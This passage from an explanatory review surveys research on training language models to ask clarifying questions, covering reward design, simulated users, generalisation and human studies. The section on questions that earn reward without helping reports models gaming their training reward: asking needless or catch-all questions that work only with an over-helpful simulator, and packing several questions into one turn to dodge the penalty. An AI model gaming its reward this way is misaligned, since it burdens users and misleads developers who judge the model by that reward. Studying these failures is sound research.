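RL on the final answer alone should be enough in theory, but the model trained that way here asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. The model learned when to ask mostly from the labels. That weakens the case for RL as a way to avoid labelling, and nobody has labelled the requests that real managers send. The gain mostly improved what the model asked. Answers after a question scored 0.768 with the gain and 0.700 without it.

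Only about 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, so roughly 60% of the full method's clarifying questions were about clear ones. But Gemma 2 9B, trained the same way, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones, with almost the same answer quality (0.774). All these results come from single training runs, so some of the difference could be luck.

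Deng and colleagues measure the gain with the clarifier itself, so that the reward reflects what it has learned from the answer. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of their model from before RL, arguing that a model that scores its own questions keeps changing the standard. When they switched to the current model, answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and the model asked for clarification on only 23% of the ambiguous questions. But the reward for Deng and colleagues' clarifier rose steadily in training, so self-scoring doesn't always fail.

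### Copying an oracle against learning from reward

Khebour and Krishnaswamy compare SFT and RL on their shopping task. SFT copies ideal examples from the oracle program described earlier, which asks questions until only one item fits and then answers. The RL methods start from the SFT model and learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question. The model can ask at most three questions, and a scripted customer always answers truthfully.

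The paper that introduces BACE tests it and two other RL methods, GRPO and ArCHer, on Qwen2.5-7B. Alongside the model that writes the replies, ArCHer trains a critic, a second set of weights that estimates how well each choice will turn out. BACE leaves the SFT model unchanged. At each turn, that model writes both a question and an answer, and a small chooser trained by RL decides which to use. BACE also keeps a list of the items that fit the customer's replies so far.

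The chooser needs training data on both asking and answering. Before RL, the researchers therefore stop 150 practice conversations at every turn, play out what follows a question and what follows an answer, and fit the chooser to the results. During RL, it still sometimes picks at random.

The test had 2,483 conversations, 782 of them ambiguous. The last three columns show how often each method asked exactly as many questions as the oracle.

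| Method | Average reward | One question needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told only to respond | 0.486 | 15.5% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Told to answer at once | 0.584 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on the oracle | 0.938 | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

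The untrained model would have done better if it had never asked questions. It asked a question in 52% of the conversations that didn't need one and in only 26% of those that did. In a smaller set of 960 conversations, 368 of its opening replies looked like questions. At least 234 of these were offers, such as to add something to the customer's cart, and six asked which item the customer meant.

GRPO and ArCHer made the SFT model slightly worse. Most of their mistakes on the harder conversations came from answering when they should have asked one more question. In one case, both narrowed eight jackets down to two and then guessed wrong, while SFT and BACE asked again. GRPO's five runs also differed widely, and one largely stopped asking second questions partway through training. In the smaller set, GRPO asked no question in 20% of the ambiguous conversations, and the spread suggests that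 one run never asked at all. This appears to conflict with the researchers' statement that GRPO kept asking in every run.

BACE did best, but beat SFT by only 0.002. Its advantage over the other RL methods may come partly from being given the list of remaining items, which they had to work out from the conversation. It was also less reliable in short runs. In one, the chooser swung between asking a question in most of the ambiguous conversations and asking in none, and at the end it asked no question in 22% of them.

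Khebour and Krishnaswamy rightly argue that SFT's decisions don't change with the cost of a question. As explained earlier, a model that copies the oracle will keep asking even at a cost of 1.2, when guessing between two jackets would be better.

Their experiments don't test this claim, because every run used a cost of 0.1, at which the oracle's decisions are close to the best possible. RL had almost no room to improve on them, and more than 99% of BACE's decisions followed the oracle's rule of asking while more than one candidate remained. A proper test would retrain the RL methods at a cost of 1.2 and check whether they stop asking where SFT keeps asking. The results show only that training on good examples can match RL when the examples already suit the cost.

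The limit also comes more from the oracle than from imitation. If a developer raised the penalty for asking a question, the oracle could take that into account and the assistant could be retrained on its new decisions. This works in a shop where a program knows every item and what the customer wants, but no program knows that much about a manager's request. RL needs only the outcome, although it also requires retraining when the penalty changes, unless the model takes the penalty as an input. SGP, one of the methods Li and colleagues use for comparison, lets the developer adjust the penalty this way.

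The test also makes it unusually easy to decide whether to ask. When the request is clear, the model's list of candidates contains only one item, so the model can decide by counting. A manager's request comes with no list of the things she might have left out. After SFT on just 150 conversations, the model made this decision almost perfectly, but it found the right item in only 33% of the conversations that needed several questions, compared with 88% after SFT on the full data.

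### Questions that earn reward without helping

RL makes a model better at earning its reward, which may not match what the manager wants. The most likely failure is that the model asks needless questions, since few of these methods fully penalize it for the effort users spend answering. When *Reasoning While Asking* rewarded only helpfulness, conversations on mathematics averaged 2.63 turns, compared with 1.80 under the full reward. Rewarding only brevity shortened conversations, but accuracy fell from 32.7% to 25.1% because the model answered too soon.

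Even the full reward didn't teach the model very well when to ask. On a separate set of reading comprehension questions, it asked for clarification on about 49% of the ambiguous questions and 29% of the clear ones, compared with about 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. The trained model was better at telling the two kinds apart, but much of the increase in asking was indiscriminate, as one would expect from a formula that never penalizes the first clarifying question.

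Vague clarifying questions are harder to catch, because they can look considerate. In one of the financial tasks, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" without naming a year. A model that Li and colleagues had prompted but not trained asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. Their trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure. A reward for information gain is higher for the second question, because a repeated request makes the right answer no more likely. Judging the questions on style may miss this difference, which could be why the clarifier trained on a judge's ratings did so badly on airline tasks.

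Some questions work only because the user is simulated, like the catch-all question described earlier, which relied on an over-helpful simulator. A model can also put five questions in one turn and be penalised for only one. Li and colleagues therefore instruct their simulator to answer only one point at a time, in under 20 words, to push back on vague questions, and never to mention figures that would give away the answer. They also penalise badly formed questions. Without the bonus for asking at the right time, about twice as many of the model's questions failed, mostly because it answered them itself or restated the request instead of asking anything.

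A strict simulator has a drawback too. A real manager might well remember Ana's day off when asked whether there is anything else to consider. A model that has practised only with strict simulators never learns that such a broad question is sometimes worth asking.

A simulator that gives wrong answers does more damage. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, it answered in line with its hidden intention in one of the eight conversations they checked by hand. A 7-billion-parameter model did so in all eight. The assistant trained with the weaker simulator asked for clarification on 46% of the ambiguous questions instead of 86%. If a simulated manager gives random answers about Ana's Thursday, asking is a waste of time, and the assistant learns to guess.

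## Whether the habit carries over to new situations and real users

Researchers tested most of the models described so far with the same kind of request and the same kind of simulated user as in training. For the manager's request, the assistant would have to plan a team's work instead of reading financial tables or identifying a jacket, and a real person would have to answer its question.

### Unfamiliar requests

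In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to question a larger one about mathematics and programming problems. At each turn, the student model wrote several candidate questions and the teacher answered each of them. The researchers kept the question after which the student solved the problem most often, and used these choices for SFT and then DPO. They chose mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B usually failed. After asking one question, the model without this training solved 51% of them at least once in five attempts, and the trained model solved 71%. After five questions, both solved about 96%.

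These gains don't show that the habit carries over, because the researchers trained and tested each model within a single subject, either mathematics or programming. The problems were also complete. On mathematics, student models gained about as much from questioning a copy of themselves, which had no extra knowledge, as from questioning a larger teacher model. A model that has learned to ask for help with complete problems may still not detect when a user's request lacks necessary information.

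The smallest change in situation is a new subject. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant on mathematical and medical questions in which a language model had removed or blurred important facts. The language model also listed what was missing from each question. During the information-gathering turns, the assistant lost 2 points for answering and 0.8 for asking about nothing on the list. It earned 0.8 for asking about some of the listed items and 1 for asking about all of them.

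The tests included science questions and reasoning puzzles as well as mathematics and medicine, and Zhao and colleagues report "strong generalization to unseen domains". They chose RL partly because SFT had generalised poorly in preliminary experiments. But the same procedure removed information from both the training and test questions, and unlike the manager's request, the shortened questions can contain clues that something is missing. One reads "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" but doesn't include the ECG, a heart tracing.

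Deng and colleagues' clarifier faced a similar change of subject when it went from retail to airline tasks, where its gain was small.

Microsoft tested a larger change with CollabLLM, the model trained on simulated continuations of its conversations. It took a version trained only on programming requests and tested it, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, some of which are ambiguous questions. The kind of missing information changed along with the task. The model had learned to ask about unstated programming requirements, such as how to handle errors, and now had to ask what a question meant.

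| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

The habit did carry over, but much of it was a general readiness to ask. Li and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA at 22%. At that share, the original model would ask for clarification on about 11 of every 100 questions, and 32% of those would be ambiguous. CollabLLM would ask for clarification on about 33 of every 100, and 35% of those would be ambiguous. This is an improvement, because CollabLLM would ask three times as often with no larger a share of unnecessary clarifying questions, though that share would still be about two-thirds. *Reasoning While Asking* reports much the same pattern for its model on reading comprehension.

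An assistant that asked questions at CollabLLM's rates would help the manager only a little. In the earlier example, a question was worth asking in 16 of her 100 requests. An assistant that asked only in those 16 would gain 20.8 over one that never asked, while one with CollabLLM's rates would gain about 2.2.

Li and colleagues looked for the opposite problem, a model that asks too many clarifying questions on tasks outside its training. They gave the version trained on financial tables 500 questions each from two trivia collections, TriviaQA and NQ Open, with a prompt that let it answer or ask for clarification. It asked on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. When it had to answer directly, it did about as well as the original model, so the training had not damaged its general knowledge.

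They interpret the low rates as restraint, but 9.4% may be too low, because AmbigQA, the dataset used in several earlier experiments, draws its questions from NQ Open and labels more than half of them ambiguous. The same model asked far more often about even the clear questions on financial tables, which suggests that part of its habit was tied to the material it had practised on.

In Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, the test closest to the manager's request uses IN3, a collection of vague and clear instructions for agents that work with software tools. A model scores well if it asks at least one question when an instruction is vague and none when it is clear. Because IN3 has no reference answers, the test can't measure whether a question was useful. An assistant would get the same credit for asking the manager which font she preferred as for asking about Ana.

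In all of these tests, the simulated user or teacher has the information the model needs and supplies it in the next turn, so none covers a constraint that only a third person knows. If the manager doesn't know about Thursday, she has to write to Ana and wait. Suppose this extra step raises the penalty for asking from 0.5 to 2. Asking is then worth 6.8, less than the 7 from choosing plan A immediately. If she knows the answer half the time, the average penalty is 1.25 and asking is worth 7.55, so the assistant should ask.

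A model that had practised only with managers who knew the answer would ask in both cases. It would also have no practice with replies such as "I'll have to check", when a good assistant might plan the rest of the project while waiting.

### How simulated users differ from people

A typical user simulator has a precisely defined goal, answers the assistant's questions immediately, and has no other tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the simulated user gave only the information the assistant had explicitly requested.

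Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training assumes a cooperative user who can answer accurately, and that they have not yet tested it with human replies. People often know less than this assumed user and volunteer more. A manager may not have decided whether speed matters more than cost, and may only think about it when the assistant asks. She may also answer a different question from the one asked, or reply two hours later from her phone.

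They add that the ambiguity labels in their data reflect the annotators' judgements, so a model trained on them may treat people unequally depending on how they phrase things. For example, a manager who writes in short, blunt sentences might get more questions than one who writes at length, even if both leave out the same fact.

Knowing the answer isn't always enough to give a useful reply. Ambati and colleagues repeated their programming experiment with teacher models of different sizes. All could solve the problems, but questioning the two smallest made the student worse. The researchers suspect these teachers steered it in unproductive directions. A manager who knows about Ana's day off could similarly mislead an assistant by replying that "everyone should be around this week", because she is thinking of the week as a whole.

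### An experiment with photographs

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, reports one of the few experiments that trained an assistant with simulated users and then tested it with people. The assistant had to find out what picture someone wanted.

The researchers began with very detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, put its questions to a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote a description of its own for an image generator. Its reward was

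reward = hidden details in the assistant's description / all hidden details

During training, the assistant asked one question for each hidden detail, so it practised choosing questions but not deciding whether to ask one. The researchers used a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion this step can cause.

On 78 new descriptions, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

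When the researchers let it decide when to stop asking questions, up to a limit of twice the number of hidden details, it tended to stop too early and recovered less.

The researchers also trained a version with impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. If B is the number of questions allowed, the chance that such a user answers at most b of them is

P(stops by question b) = (b / B)^1.5

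When eight questions are allowed, for example, about 35% of the impatient users stop after four or fewer. The researchers expected the version trained with these users to ask its most valuable questions first, but it gained no clear advantage. Even when tested with impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

They therefore used the version trained with patient users in a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The system then generated the image.

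| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the image made from the assistant's final description with one made from the participant's first prompt. A separate model measured similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large, and its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions. It also did better on three other comparisons between the images and texts.

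A model trained entirely with simulated users asked real people better questions, but the advantage was much smaller than in simulation. Across the four measures, training raised similarity by 0.014 to 0.034 when the users were real people and by 0.040 to 0.195 when they were simulated. One likely reason is that real people left less out. Half of their first prompts had at least 74 words, whereas the researchers had deliberately removed details from the simulated requests.

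Participants answered fewer questions, but each exchange took more reading and writing. After adjustment, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The training reward counted recovered details but not words, so it encouraged the assistant to seek several details with one question.

People may have stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions were more tiring. The study didn't measure how tiring people found the questions.

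The time saved may also have little to do with the questions. The trained assistant generated about half as many tokens per round, 2,698 instead of 5,563, mainly because it did less hidden reasoning before each question. Some of the 94 seconds that participants saved may therefore have come from shorter waits.

The task suits clarifying questions unusually well because participants could look up any answer in the photograph in front of them, much as the simulator could. Both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them, so the study doesn't show whether the trained one could recognise a request that needed no question. The manager has nothing comparable to look at when the assistant asks about Ana, and she may want it to decide many details without her.

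### Writing with CollabLLM

Microsoft's study of CollabLLM gave people a more open-ended task. It recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each worked with the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with a prompt that encouraged clarifying questions, or CollabLLM. Participants rated their own documents from 1 to 10.

CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.50, and 57% of its users gave a rating from 9 to 10, compared with 39% for the original model. On average, though, CollabLLM beat the better of the other two assistants by only 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, according to Microsoft's summary.

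The difference in time was clearer. People using CollabLLM finished 10.4% sooner than those using the original model and 15.6% sooner than those using the prompted one. These figures imply that the prompt made the task about 6% longer. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over." CollabLLM had a milder form of the same fault, and one of its users had to repeat information.

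The original model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth turns of the conversations, while those of the other two assistants rose. This suggests that people will put up with questions over a longer piece of work if they can see the work improving. However, the study compares whole assistants, so it can't show how much of CollabLLM's advantage came from its questions. CollabLLM's training also rewarded efficiency and engagement, and several participants praised how the assistant guided them through the writing one part at a time.

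These participants were also working on their own blog posts and stories, so they could answer most questions by deciding what they preferred. The manager's preferences don't determine whether Ana is free.

### Time, patience and private facts

The two studies suggest that how much a question burdens the user depends heavily on how good it is. In both, the trained assistant saved people time compared with an assistant that asked worse questions. A fixed penalty of 0.5 per question, as in the example of the manager, doesn't reflect this. The penalty would be the same for a short question about Thursday and a 40-word question about everyone's availability, skills and preferences.

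Neither study measured how often needless questions make people give up. CollabLLM's participants had to continue for at least eight turns. In the photograph study, people could stop answering at any time, and half of them stopped after three questions or fewer in a typical round, even though the researchers had offered a bonus for good results. But they still got their image when they stopped, whereas a manager who grows tired of questions might close the window and divide up the work herself.

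People also give up on assistants that misunderstand them. Among WildChat users who had held more than one conversation, Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. They also describe an older telephone system, built by Horvitz and Paek, that predicted when a conversation was going badly and transferred the caller to a human operator early, which reduced frustration and abandoned calls. An assistant that asks too little therefore loses users too, and a fair comparison would count both kinds of loss.

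Clarifying questions may also lead users to disclose sensitive facts unintentionally. Shaikh and colleagues warn of this risk but don't measure how often it happens. The facts may be about someone other than the user. In the manager's request, for example, the plan depends only on whether Ana can work on Thursday. If the assistant asks why she is away, the manager may mention a hospital appointment or a custody hearing without Ana having any say.

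How researchers reward questions could make this more likely. A reward for recovered information is the same whether or not the detail is private, and Zhao and colleagues give the highest reward to a question that covers everything on the list at once. In the photograph study, the trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and got longer answers. Longer answers are harmless when someone is describing a picture of a street, but a long answer about a colleague is more likely to contain something the plan doesn't need.

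"Is Ana free on Thursday?" avoids most of this, because the assistant needs only a yes or no. The question is still worth 1.8 if the manager doesn't explain the reason, and an explanation doesn't raise that value. A developer could therefore penalise questions that invite more personal detail than the decision requires, in the same way as questions that take too much of the user's time.

### Written rules and measured behaviour

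Under OpenAI's published rule, an assistant should generally attempt an answer and state its assumption rather than ask a question. Most of these training methods encourage questions more than that rule does. Under the rule, CollabLLM's questions about more than a quarter of the clear items in Abg-CoQA would look like a fault.

But a model may not follow the rule its developer wrote. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, GPT-5.4 seldom asked about the shortened research queries, which could be consistent with a preference for stating assumptions. Yet the agents in that study most often neither asked a question nor stated an assumption, and gave no sign that anything was missing.

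Records of real use are also hard to compare with a rule. Shaikh and colleagues analysed conversations from Bing Chat, a service with millions of users, but could not see the system prompt, the standing instructions that Microsoft gave the model. If those instructions told it to answer promptly, the low rate of questions would partly reflect them and not only the model's training. The same model might ask more clarifying questions in another company's product.
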